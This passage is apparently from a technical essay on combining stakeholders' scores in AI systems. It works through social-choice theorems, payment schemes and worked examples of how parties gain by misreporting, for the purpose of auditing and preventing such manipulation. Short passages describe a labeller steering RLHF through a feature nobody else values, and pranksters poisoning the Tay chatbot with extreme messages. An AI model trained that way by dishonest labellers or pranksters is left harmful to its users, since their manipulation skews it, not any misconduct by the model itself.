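In *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, Muandet (2022) found that the problem also arises before anyone builds an arbitrator, when a model learns from several sources of data. Each source might be a hospital that can measure how many errors a candidate model makes on its own patients. The hospitals then correspond to the parties, the candidate models to the actions, and a lower error to a higher score.

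Muandet requires a learning algorithm to satisfy unanimity, independence and basic consistency, and to make the same choice when each source's errors are multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, both specific to that source. With at least three sources, the only algorithm that meets these conditions minimises the errors of a single source and ignores the others. Muandet calls the lack of comparability between sources one of the main obstacles to learning from varied data.

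Adding up the hospitals' error rates avoids the impossibility result because it violates Muandet's condition that units shouldn't matter. Multiplying one hospital's errors by ten changes the sum. There is no reason to require the condition if every hospital counts misdiagnosed patients in the same way. But if one counts patients and another counts the cost of treating them, the condition is reasonable and the total means very little.

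Recent methods for language models also have to drop one of the conditions. Liu and colleagues' GDPO doesn't satisfy independence, so that the units of the rewards don't matter. Yang and colleagues' office assistant deliberately allows a dictator, at least on matters where the chief executive has the final say.

MAVIS satisfies a probabilistic form of independence. The odds of one token against another depend only on those two tokens' scores and original probabilities, whatever else is on the list. But the odds also depend on the units of the scores. With the settings used earlier for the three-stakeholder example, the odds of $x$ against $y$ are about 1 to 7. Multiplying A's scores by ten changes the odds to about 22,000 to 1. Choosing at random therefore doesn't remove the need for comparable scores.

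## Finding who gains by misreporting a component

All the rules in the last comparison take the scores as given, but the parties may be able to choose what they report. A party that knows the rule can ask whether a different report would have led to an action it prefers. An auditor can ask the same question, and under the summing rule can answer it using only subtraction.

### The procedure

We check one party at a time, holding everyone else's reports fixed. We list the actions that the party truly prefers to the current choice. If there are none, the party has nothing to gain. Otherwise, for each action on the list, we work out the smallest misreport that would bring it about.

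Write $S_{-i}(a)$ for the sum of every score for action $a$ except party $i$'s own. Party $i$ gets action $a$ if its reported scores $r_i$ satisfy

$$r_i(a) - r_i(b) \;>\; S_{-i}(b) - S_{-i}(a)$$

for every other action $b$.

In the three-stakeholder example, honest reports lead to $y$, but A prefers $x$. B's and C's scores sum to 2 for $x$, 12 for $y$ and 14 for $z$. To get $x$ chosen, A must report it as more than 10 points better than $y$ and more than 12 points better than $z$. The true gaps are 4 and 10, so A can do this by multiplying all its values by any factor above 2.5. If A multiplies by 3, the reported totals are 32 for $x$, 30 for $y$ and 14 for $z$. A gains 4, B loses 7 and C loses 3, so the true total falls from 18 to 12.

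B already gets its favourite action. C would rather have $z$, and the same steps show that C can get it with a smaller lie than A needs.

| Party | Wants | Multiplier needed | Change to a single score that works | Party's gain | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | Above 2.5 | $x$ above 16 | 4 | Falls from 18 to 12 |
| B | Nothing better | – | – | – | – |
| C | $z$ | Above 1.8 | $z$ above 14, or $y$ below 1 | 5 | Falls from 18 to 14 |

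The smallest misreport depends on what the party controls. If A can shift several scores, it only has to raise $x$ and lower $y$ by slightly more than 3 points each. A programmer who sets a component's rewards can multiply them all with one edit, while someone who answers comparison questions can change only the answers.

An auditor usually sees only the reports, but can work backwards from them. Given A's reports of 30, 18 and 0, the auditor would find that $x$ wins under A's true values only if A overstated them by a factor of less than 1.2. A's scale is therefore worth checking before anyone acts on the result, though this doesn't show that A lied.

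### Limiting the reports

A builder might respond by accepting only scores between 0 and 10. A already gives $x$ the maximum score of 10, so the total for $x$ can't exceed 12. B and C together give $z$ 14, so no report by A can make $x$ win. But C can still make $z$ win by reporting 0 for $y$, which makes the totals 12 for $x$, 13 for $y$ and 14 for $z$.

The same misreport fails under range normalisation. C's scores of 2, 0 and 10 become 0.2, 0 and 1, so $z$ totals 1.571, still below $y$'s 1.600. C can't lower $y$'s total or raise $z$'s any further, and A can't make $x$ win either, so nobody can gain by misreporting.

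C can gain less by misreporting under the other three rules from the earlier comparison. Under the Borda count, C can rank $y$ last, which gives each action three points. Under the largest-minimum rule or the Nash product, C can report 0 for $y$, and every action then scores zero. If the arbitrator breaks these ties at random, C gets an average of 5.67 instead of the 5 it would get by reporting honestly. A would lose by forcing the same tie, since its average would be 5.33 instead of 6.

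Range normalisation does not rule out profitable misreporting. Suppose B valued $z$ at 4.5 instead of 4. Honest reports would still lead to $y$, but if C reported 0 for $y$, the totals would be 1.600 for $y$ and 1.643 for $z$, so C's lie would work.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a rule picks one action from the parties' rankings, accepts every possible ranking and can pick at least three different actions, then it is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, meaning that a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking.

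Menton and Singh (2018) explain in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* that the proof builds on a conjecture by the economist William Vickrey. He suggested that a rule based on rankings is strategyproof exactly when it satisfies independence and unanimity. Arrow's theorem then implies that any such rule has a dictator. The restriction to rankings matters because the raw sum meets both conditions but is not strategyproof.

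Suppose a strategyproof rule takes rankings without ties, and the choice moves from $a$ to $b$ when one party changes its ranking. The old ranking must have put $a$ above $b$, or the party could have gained by falsely submitting the new one. The new ranking must put $b$ above $a$, or a party who held it could gain by falsely submitting the old one. So the choice can move from $a$ to $b$ only if $b$ overtakes $a$ in that party's ranking.

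Now use the rule to build an overall ranking. To compare $a$ with $b$, move both to the top of every list, keep each party's order between them, and see which one the rule picks. It will pick one of the two, because no other action overtakes them. This overall ranking meets Arrow's conditions:

- Rearranging the other actions doesn't affect the result, so independence holds.
- If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, the rule picks $a$, so unanimity holds.
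- If three actions are at the top of every list, the rule picks one of them. That action still wins when either of the others drops down, so the three can't form a cycle.

By Arrow's theorem, the overall ranking has a dictator. The rule always picks the dictator's favourite, say $a$. If it picked $b$ instead, it would still pick $b$ after $a$ and $b$ were moved to the top of every list. The overall ranking would then put $b$ above $a$, contradicting the dictator's preference.

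Gibbard's 1973 paper, *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, covers systems in which each party may send any kind of message, such as a ranking, a table of scores, a demonstration or a series of dial turns. Gibbard called a system straightforward if each party always has one message that serves it best, whatever the others send. He proved that a system with at least three possible outcomes can be straightforward only if one party is a dictator. The result applies to numerical reports, so a builder can't avoid it by designing a better reporting form.

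The theorem establishes only that some party could gain by misreporting in some situation. It doesn't establish how common such situations are, how much the party would gain or whether the party could recognise the opportunity. In the original example, no party could gain under range normalisation, although a half-point change to the example would make a gain possible. An auditor therefore has to run the procedure on the decisions a system actually faces.

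With only two actions, the theorem doesn't apply and majority voting is strategyproof, but the summing rule can still be manipulated. If $z$ were unavailable, A could multiply its values by 3 and win by 32 to 30.

### Rules that choose at random

Choosing at random makes the effect of a lie uncertain, but it removes the incentive to lie only under a limited set of rules. Gibbard proved this in 1977 for rules that turn rankings into probabilities, where a party gains from a lie if it raises the party's expected utility. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules of two simple types: those where a single party's ranking determines the result, and those where only two actions can ever be chosen.

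Suppose a builder also wants the system to be certain to choose an action whenever every party ranks it first. With three or more actions, the only strategyproof rule is then random dictatorship, which picks a party at random, with fixed probabilities, and takes that party's favourite action. In 1980 Aanund Hylland proved that this also holds for rules that use numerical utilities. A strategyproof rule that meets the builder's condition therefore can't take account of how strongly C prefers $z$.

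MAVIS draws each token at random with probabilities based on the summed scores, but it is not a lottery of the kind Gibbard described. With the settings from the earlier three-stakeholder example, C's expected value is 5.65 if everyone reports honestly. C can raise this to 7.60 by reporting 15 for $z$.

Random choice also gives B a reason to lie. Under the summing rule B had nothing to gain, because the arbitrator always took $y$. A MAVIS-type system takes $y$ only 71 per cent of the time, so B can raise its expected value from 5.76 to 6.44 by reporting 10 for $y$ instead of 7. Exaggeration no longer has to reach a threshold to work, so each party benefits from overstating the value of its favourite action even slightly.

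### Why rescaling is the easiest lie

A programmer can multiply a component's scores just by multiplying its rewards. Humphrys proves in an appendix that multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ multiplies every action value by $c$ and leaves the component's preferred policy unchanged. Testing the component alone therefore won't reveal the change, just as it won't reveal an accidental mismatch of scale. Humphrys calls the multiplication exaggeration and treats it as a way for a designer to make a component stronger or weaker, but a dishonest programmer could use it just as easily.

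A component with only two rewards, one for success and one for everything else, has the same policy whatever the numbers are, provided success earns more. Its strength depends on the gap between the two rewards. Humphrys points out that rewards of 8 and 5 make a stronger component than 2 and 0, which make a stronger one than 10 and 9. An auditor who looked for the largest reward would therefore pick the weakest of the three. Humphrys was writing about his own arbitration method, but the gap matters in the same way to a sum.

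With three or more rewards, a programmer who misreports them has to be more careful. Suppose one course of action brings the lowest reward four times, then the highest reward once, and then the middle reward forever. Another brings the middle reward throughout. Raising only the highest reward can make the first course better than the second, which changes what the component does on its own. A test that compares its behaviour with an earlier version's could catch that change, but would miss a programmer who multiplied all three rewards by the same number.

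Multiplying one's scores also can't backfire under the summing rule, as long as nobody else changes their reports. Let $u$ be the party's true values and $S$ the others' summed scores. Suppose the arbitrator picks $a$ when the party is honest, and $b$ when it multiplies its scores by $k > 1$. Then

$$u(a) + S(a) \ge u(b) + S(b) \quad\text{and}\quad k\,u(b) + S(b) \ge k\,u(a) + S(a).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(k-1)\,(u(b) - u(a)) \ge 0$, so the party likes $b$ at least as much as $a$. The same argument applies to whole policies if the components learn on-policy and the system maximises their total exactly. A party can therefore exaggerate without knowing anything about the others. Stability concerns what happens when several parties exaggerate at once.

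Someone who trains a component by comparing options can exaggerate the strength of a preference without misstating which option they prefer. In the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent answers produce a larger gap between the values of two options. Suppose a person would honestly pick $y$ over $z$ 73 per cent of the time. If they hide their doubts and pick $y$ 95 per cent of the time, the gap grows from 1 to about 3, even though each answer looks reasonable on its own.

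Normalisation removes the multiplier, so this kind of lie no longer works. Lies that change the proportions between scores, such as C's report of 0 for $y$, can still work.

### What a manipulator has to know

When a cap or normalisation stops a party from simply exaggerating its scores, the party usually has to understate its score for an action it likes fairly well to gain by misreporting. To do this, it needs to know how the others' combined scores differ between actions, but not who holds which values.

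Misreporting on a wrong guess can leave A worse off than reporting honestly. Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 10, and A tries to get $x$ by reporting 0 for $y$. The totals for $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 12, 12 and 14, so the arbitrator picks $z$, which is worth nothing to A, whereas A would have got 6 by reporting honestly.

C's lie is also risky. If B valued $x$ at 5 instead of 0, the honest totals would be 17, 18 and 14, and the arbitrator would still choose $y$. If C then reported 0 for $y$, the totals would become 17, 13 and 14, and C would get $x$, worth 2, instead of $y$, worth 5. Reporting 0 for $x$ as well wouldn't help, because $x$ would still lead by 15 to 14.

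Menton and Singh describe a murder case that the Roman senate decided in about 105 CE. Senators favoured acquittal, banishment or death in roughly equal numbers. The senate usually voted on guilt first and then on punishment, which would probably have led to banishment. Pliny the Younger led the acquittal group, which was slightly larger than the other two, so he persuaded the senate to hold a single vote on all three options. But the supporters of the death penalty feared an acquittal and voted for banishment. Pliny had tried to manipulate the procedure while assuming that everyone else would vote honestly.

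Manipulating the summing rule takes little computation. A party that knows the others' totals for $m$ actions can check every possible target with fewer than $m^2$ subtractions. Some researchers had hoped that manipulation would be too hard to compute. Menton and Singh survey voting systems in which finding the winner is easy but finding a successful lie for a small group of voters is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

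### Simulated manipulators

Lying is harder to plan when people communicate through behaviour instead of scores. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that serves several people without knowing what they value. Each person first demonstrates a path through a small grid. The robot infers a reward from the demonstrations, then uses it to try to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs.

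The inference method looks for a reward under which the robot would visit each kind of square as often as the demonstrators did on average, so it is easy to work out how to mislead the robot. If one of two people wants the robot to visit a certain kind of square 6 times, and the other person's path visits it twice, the first person should visit it 10 times to bring the average to 6. With $N$ people, the best demonstration comes as close as possible to $N$ times the desired count minus everyone else's visits.

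Fickinger and colleagues tested this with two simulated people on a grid of 30 squares. One person was always honest, and a program searched for the other's best demonstration. This second person valued three features of the squares at 0.9, 1 and 0. Honesty was the second person's best choice when the honest person valued only the first feature, but when the honest person valued only the third, the best path the program found for the second person was not the honest one. The same person can therefore have a reason to lie in one group and not in another.

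A second paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proved that a manipulator can find its best demonstration in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The calculation was very fast in their grid test. Both papers concern a robot that pools all demonstrations and infers a single reward, so they aren't direct tests of separately learned components. But the misleading demonstrations work by exaggeration, as A's and C's reports did.

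The second paper also considers demonstrations that have consequences of their own. Someone who shows a robot how to pick fruit may keep the fruit, so they lose something by giving a misleading demonstration. Let $\beta$ be the weight they give to these direct results relative to what the robot does later. In the grid test, the simulated manipulator became honest once $\beta$ exceeded 100, and the total payoff rose significantly.

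In a smaller case, three people each vote for one of three options, ties are broken by lot, and each person's values for the options add up to 1. A voter can gain by lying only when the other two split their votes between that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth one third on average, while a vote for the second choice makes that option win. If votes have no direct consequences, lying helps whenever the second choice is worth more than one third, which is true for one third of all possible sets of values.

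Now suppose that voters also receive the value of whatever they vote for, so that $\beta = 1$. Someone who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 does better with an honest vote (0.833) than with the lie (0.8). The share of values for which a lie could benefit the voter falls to one ninth.

Fickinger and colleagues also prove a general bound. They say that if all rewards are whole numbers up to $M$, every rule becomes straightforward when $\beta$ is greater than $M$. This is clearly right for a task with one step, because a lie loses the demonstrator at least $\beta$ and gains at most $M$. But over many steps, a demonstrator could give up a single point and gain up to $M$ at every step the robot takes. A builder with a longer task should therefore multiply the bound by the number of steps.

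### Strategic feedback for language models

More recent work studies misreporting by people who train language models by comparing answers. Zhong and colleagues proposed a method for maximising the sum of several people's rewards, assuming that people give honest feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that the method isn't strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest labeller can make the resulting policy almost as bad as possible.

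In the proof, one labeller strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature that nobody values. For example, if the answers this labeller wants happen to be the only ones in verse, the labeller could claim to love verse. The others have no reason to express a view on verse, so their feedback doesn't offset the claim.

An auditor could miss this if they checked only whether the labeller had exaggerated known disagreements. To catch it, they could also list the features that drive each component's scores and ask whether the stakeholder has a plausible reason to care about them. The result is a worst-case proof, though, and doesn't measure how real labellers behave.

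### Evidence from real users

There is little evidence that people misreport to steer a system of this kind. The closest case is in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), which describes Cobot, a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Any user could reward or punish it. Cobot learned separate values for each user and combined those of the users who were present. Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly because they expected a few people to train Cobot far more than others, and didn't want those people to control it.

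Over five months in 2000, Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Of these, 218 gave 20 or fewer, while one, User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. User M liked roll calls, a word game in which people announce that they share some opinion. Two of Cobot's nine actions started roll calls, and the policy it learned for User M chose them 99 per cent of the time. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls whenever User M was in the room and became more even again when User M left.

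This shows that a determined user could steer the system, but not that anyone lied. User M may have loved roll calls. The size of a reward wouldn't show whether a user lied either, because users could reward the same action several times and Cobot added up the results. User S, another keen trainer, gave an average of about 1.5 points of feedback per action, compared with User M's 1.0. User S could have been exaggerating, or just showing approval more emphatically.

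Cobot combined its users' preferences by a method of Shelton's that gives everyone present the same total number of votes. A program casts the votes for each user and adjusts them until they reach an equilibrium, where no user could do better with different votes. Shelton says this ensures that no one could gain by lying about their rewards. But the program votes according to preferences it infers from those rewards. A user who gave false rewards would change the inferred preferences, and perhaps the votes cast for other people, so the equilibrium doesn't in itself rule out a gain from lying.

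Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, offers clearer evidence of deliberate steering. Fickinger and colleagues recount that, in less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to mix racist comments into its conversation by sending it a great many extreme messages. Tay learned from everyone's messages and didn't add up separate values for each user, so the case provides little evidence about the summing rule. But it shows that some people will feed a system extreme inputs when they lose nothing by doing so.

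A builder can't tell from reward logs alone how often people misreport. Users M and S both gave Cobot less feedback as it learned what they liked, so a drop in rewards could mean that a user is satisfied. To detect misreporting, the builder needs a second measure of what each person wants, such as the choices they make when they know the system won't learn from them.

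## Removing the gain from misreporting

A builder who can't tell from the logs whether anyone is lying can still try to make lying unprofitable, for example by keeping the summing rule and charging the parties for their influence over the choice. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a party might rank the possible outcomes in any order. That assumption fails once outcomes include payments, since everyone would rather pay less.

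### Charging each party for its influence

The standard scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which bears the names of three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. In its usual form, each party makes a Clarke payment, equal to what its presence costs the others. If $S_{-i}(a)$ is again the sum of the other parties' scores for action $a$, and $a^*$ is the action the arbitrator takes, party $i$ pays

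$$p_i = \max_b S_{-i}(b) - S_{-i}(a^*).$$

In the three-stakeholder example, the arbitrator would take $z$ without A, which is worth 14 to B and C together. With A there, it takes $y$, which is worth 12 to them, so A pays 2. Without B, it would take $x$, which is worth 12 to A and C together, while $y$ is worth 11 to them, so B pays 1. Without C, it would still take $y$, so C pays nothing.

Under the formula, A pays 12 if the arbitrator chooses $x$, 2 if it chooses $y$ and nothing if it chooses $z$, whatever A reports. The table subtracts each party's payment for each option from its true value for that option.

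| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 12 = −2 | 6 − 2 = **4** | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B | 0 − 0 = 0 | 7 − 1 = **6** | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| C | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 − 0 = **5** | 10 − 9 = 1 |

Each party does best with $y$, the action that honest reports produce. If A triples its report, it gets $x$ but pays 12 for something worth 10. If C claims that $z$ is worth 15, it gets $z$ but pays 9 for something worth 10, so it ends up with 1 instead of 5.

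The general proof is short. Let $u_i$ be party $i$'s true values. After paying, the party has

$$u_i(a^*) - p_i = \left[u_i(a^*) + S_{-i}(a^*)\right] - \max_b S_{-i}(b).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the party reports. The bracket is the total of the party's true values and the others' reports, and the arbitrator maximises that total if the party reports honestly. No other report can do better, whatever the others report, so the party doesn't need to know anything about them to choose its best report.

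The scheme assumes that a point of value is worth a fixed amount of money, which also determines how to compare the parties' units. A programmer who multiplies a component's scores by ten, on purpose or by accident, will get a larger bill. But what people are willing to pay depends on what they have, so a sum of money values gives more weight to the rich. Giving everyone the same number of credits avoids this only if people have a reason to save them.

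### Which rules payments can make truthful

Kevin Roberts showed in *The Characterization of Implementable Choice Rules* (1979) that payments work for hardly any rule except a sum. He assumed that there are at least three actions, that each of them wins under some set of reports, and that the parties may have any values at all. If honesty is always each party's best policy under some scheme of payments, the rule must then take the action with the largest value of

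$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(a) + c(a),$$

where the weights are fixed, none is negative and at least one is positive. The constant $c(a)$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for each action. (Putting all the weight on one party gives a dictatorship.) The payments work as before, except that each party's bill is the others' weighted loss, including any change in $c$, divided by its own weight.

Harsanyi derived almost the same formula from assumptions about lotteries. Roberts's result gives a builder a separate reason to use a sum, because under his conditions no payment can make the largest-minimum rule, the Nash product or the range-normalised sum truthful.

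Under the largest-minimum rule, prices cannot always remove the gain from misreporting. Suppose A scores $x$, $y$ and $z$ at 20, 16 and 10, and C scores them at 2, 5 and 10. If B's values are 0, 7 and 4, the rule picks $y$, where the worst-off party has 5. If B's values are 10, 18 and 14, it picks $z$, where the worst-off party has 10. Each action must have a single price for B, because if two reports led to the same action at different prices, B would choose the one with the lower charge. B reports the lower values honestly only if $y$ costs at most 3 more than $z$, and the higher values only if $y$ costs at least 4 more, so no pair of prices makes B honest in both cases.

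### Surpluses and collusion

The parties in the example pay 3 in total, and someone has to receive it. Refunding it to them equally, 1 each, gives A a new reason to lie. If A reports $x$ at 15, the arbitrator still takes $y$ and A still pays 2, but B's payment rises from 1 to 6 and C's from 0 to 2. A's share of the refund then rises from 1 to 3.33.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the late 1970s that if the parties may have any values, no truthful rule that always chooses the highest total can have payments that always add up to zero. The surplus can go to someone with no stake in the choice, but it shouldn't go to whoever draws up the list of actions, because that person could add actions to increase the payments. For example, adding an action worth 0 to A, 7 to B and 10 to C would raise A's payment from 2 to 5. The choice would still be $y$, since the new action totals only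 17.

The proof of truthfulness also covers only one party misreporting at a time. If A and B both report 30 for $y$, the arbitrator would still choose $y$ if either report were removed, so both payments fall to zero. The recipient of the payments loses 3, and nobody else is harmed. A and C can do more damage by both reporting 30 for $x$, which gets them $x$ with no payments. A then has 10 instead of 4, and C has 2 instead of 5, so A can pay C 4 points' worth of money and both will be better off than if they had reported honestly. B gets nothing, and the true total falls from 18 to 12.

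One person with two accounts can manipulate the result without a partner. If A registers twice and each time reports 20 for $x$ and 0 for the other actions, $x$ wins by 42 to 14 and A pays nothing on either account. A builder who relies on payments therefore has to verify who the parties are.

### When one choice leads to another

The calculation so far treats each decision as the last. Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended it to sequences of decisions in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010). Let $W_{-i}(s)$ be the largest discounted total that the other parties could obtain from state $s$ onwards if the system ignored party $i$. At each step party $i$ pays

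$$p_i = W_{-i}(s) - \Big[\sum_{j \ne i} r_j(s,a^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,W_{-i}(s')\Big],$$

which is how much the others lose, now and later, because the system took $a^*$ at this step. The guarantee is slightly weaker than for a single decision: honesty is best at every step provided that the other parties are honest too.

On-policy components don't supply the numbers this formula needs. In the version of the example in which $y$ leads to a second choice, the options are $p$ (worth 6 to A), $q$ (worth 7 to B) and $r$ (worth 5 to C). Suppose the only alternative to $y$ is an action $v$, which gives B 8 at once and the others nothing. The system takes $v$, because $y$ followed by $q$ would produce only 7. Without B it would take $y$ and then $p$, so B ought to pay 6. But A's on-policy component scores $y$ at 0, because with B present $q$ would follow it. A builder who computed the payment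 from the learned scores would charge B nothing, so B could exaggerate freely.

The system therefore has to learn the best policy for all the parties together and the best policy with each party left out in turn, which makes $n+1$ policies for $n$ parties. The drQ rule can do this when applied to the remaining components, because it learns about one policy while the system follows another. It still needs experience of what happens under the other policies, so a system that always takes $v$ never learns what $p$ is worth to A.

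### Payments for training language models

The same expense arises when the system is a language model. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which scores possible answers. The provider trains the model to maximise the sum of the groups' expected rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for departing from the original model.

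Groups can still gain by misreporting when their reports are scaled to a common range. Sun and colleagues require every reward to be at least 0 and fix either the maximum or the sum at 1. A group that scores three answers at 1, 0.6 and 0.2 can gain by reporting less than 0.2 for the worst answer, whatever the other groups report, as long as the trained model gives every answer a nonzero probability. If the lowest score is already 0, a group can usually gain by misreporting in some other way.

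Their remedy is a Clarke payment in which the penalty serves as Roberts's constant $c(a)$. For common penalties, any other truthful scheme differs from this one only by an amount that a group's own report can't affect. If training errors shift each score by at most $\varepsilon$, a group with $w_i$ members can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its rewards.

Computing the payments exactly takes one extra training run for each group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. A provider can compare the final model with versions saved during the same run. This needs no extra training runs, but it loses the strict guarantee of truthfulness because a group's report also affects the saved versions. Alternatively, the provider can shorten the extra runs, which preserves truthfulness but may produce negative payments.

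Their experiments used Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, and two pairs of simulated groups. In the first pair, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, one wanted good summaries and the other wanted faithful ones. They tested two lies, inflating the group's size and shifting its rewards away from the other group's. Both lies got the group a model it preferred, but the payment always cancelled the gain. This supports the arithmetic, but the provider chose the best of a fixed set of blended models, a case in which the theorem already guarantees the result. The experiments also don't test whether real departments would understand the payment well enough to report honestly.

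People who can only compare options can't submit a table of values for the payment formula. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) therefore learn each person's costs separately from that person's comparisons, then compute the payments from those costs. Their example is a grid operator that pays households to shift their heating or laundry. With $K$ comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons needed depends on how many features determine a person's costs, not on how many allocations are possible.

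This is the work on payments that comes closest to separately learned value components. It assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that the operator knows how consistently each person answers. If the operator is wrong about someone's consistency, that person's learned values will have the wrong scale, and so will the payments.

Other schemes reward people for the quality of their answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives more weight in later rounds to workers whose feedback proves accurate, and reports better fine-tuned models than the schemes it was compared with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods such as the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Rewarding accuracy makes sense when the workers are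 judging the same fact. But when A prefers $x$ and C prefers $z$, neither is inaccurate, and a scheme that reduced the weight of whoever disagreed with the majority would punish honest disagreement.

### Drawing lots

Kleine Buening and colleagues regard payments as often impractical, and a household robot cannot realistically charge children. Without payments, a builder can remove the gain from lying by ignoring how strongly people feel. The simplest way is random dictatorship, the rule from Hylland's theorem, which draws one party by lot and takes its favourite action, so nobody can gain by naming a different favourite.

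In the example, the system would select $x$, $y$ or $z$ with equal probability, and the expected true total would be 14.67, compared with 18 for the honest sum. A's expected value would fall from 6 to 5.33 and B's from 7 to 3.67, while C's would rise from 5 to 5.67.

The loss can be much larger. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Ecoffet and Lehman, describes two moral theories, one that values three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and another that values them at 100, 99 and 0. Random dictatorship never takes the middle action, which would almost entirely satisfy both. It also gives fanatical theories a chance to act. If a theory with 0.1 per cent of the weight favours shutting down the internet forever, and the system draws a new dictator at every step, there is a 63 per cent chance that the system will shut it down within 1,000 steps.

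Drawing one dictator for a whole task makes disasters rarer and keeps the rule truthful when decisions come in sequence. If the system draws again at every step, a party's best action now depends on what the others would do later, and therefore on what they have reported. Many copies of the system would still mean many draws, so a builder should first remove any action that no stakeholder may impose on the rest.

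### Vote budgets

Shelton's voting method, which Cobot used, takes a middle course. It takes account of what matters most to each party, but gives everyone the same number of votes to spend. Each party $i$ divides one unit of effort $e_i(s)$ among the states. Within each state it divides its vote $v_i(s,a)$, which also adds up to 1, among the actions. The system then takes action $a$ with probability

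$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i e_i(s)\,v_i(s,a)}{\sum_i e_i(s)}.$$

The program, rather than the parties, chooses these votes. It infers an ideal policy and how much each state matters from each party's rewards, and assumes that the party's return falls as the actual policy moves away from the ideal. It then works out every party's best votes, updates them all at the same time, and repeats this until the votes reach an equilibrium.

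In Shelton's two-loop test, both simulated users spent most of their votes on the one state where they disagreed about something important. The agent picked a loop at random there and travelled round it quickly. In another test, the agent delivered cargo to several receivers. When Shelton removed one receiver, the policy adjusted without further learning, because the program had stored what each party wanted and only had to recompute the votes.

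Shelton gives no proof of his claim that nobody can gain by lying about their rewards. The claim is true in a simple case but not in general.

With one state and two actions, a policy is a single number, the probability of the first action. Suppose A's ideal is 0.9, B's is 0.5 and C's is 0.2. The program gives A's whole vote to the first action, gives C's whole vote to the second and splits B's evenly, so the probability is 0.5. A can't raise it by claiming an ideal of 1, because A's whole vote already goes to the first action, and claiming an ideal below 0.5 could only lower it. With $n$ parties, the result is always the median of their ideals and the fixed numbers $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that medians of this kind are strategyproof when each party likes a result less the further it lies from that party's ideal on either side, so Shelton is right in this case.

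With three actions, a party can gain by pretending not to care about something that another party will vote for anyway. Suppose B is out of the room, A's ideal is to take $x$ half the time and $y$ half the time, and C's is to divide the time between $y$ and $z$. If both give honest rewards, A's program puts two thirds of its vote on $x$ and one third on $y$. C's program puts one third on $y$ and two thirds on $z$, and the system takes each action a third of the time. If A instead rewards only $x$, A's whole vote goes to $x$, and C's program has to support $y$ alone:

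| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Time on $x$ or $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A honest | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| A rewards only $x$ | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

By Shelton's own measure, the distance between the policy and A's ideal falls from 0.41 to 0.35, so A gains by lying.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested a related method, Nash voting, on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent intervenes. Their parties are moral theories, each a learner with a budget of votes to use over an episode. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while their version of deontology counts only harm the agent causes. Each theory put its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the greater weight won however large $X$ was. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the stakes of the second were unknown, the theories saved some votes for it, and the stakes then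 had some influence on the outcome of the first.

Nash voting also missed compromises. In one version of the trolley problem, pushing a large man onto the tracks to stop the trolley is worth −1 to utilitarianism and −4 to deontology, diverting the trolley is worth −2 and −1, and doing nothing is worth $-X$ and 0. With $X = 5$ and equal weights, diverting has the best total, at −3, while the other two options each total −5. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert. It occasionally did when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they would face, which suggests that the problem comes from tactical voting against a known opponent.

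Their alternative, variance voting, computes each theory's votes from its on-policy action values and gives all the theories the same variance. It compromised between theories and responded to the stakes. But adding a doomsday button, an action that neither theory wanted, changed many of its choices, while Nash voting was unaffected. These results come from one training run per variant in very small worlds, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how often it matters.

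Variance voting prevents tactical voting because the theories don't cast their own votes. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this is easier for theories represented by programs than for people. If the action values come from people's reports, people can again gain by lying. In the three-stakeholder example with B's value for $z$ raised to 4.5, variance scaling still selects $y$ if everyone reports honestly. If C instead reports 5, 0 and 10, the totals become 0.03 for $y$ and 0.16 for $z$, so C gets $z$.

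### Strategyproof learning from comparisons

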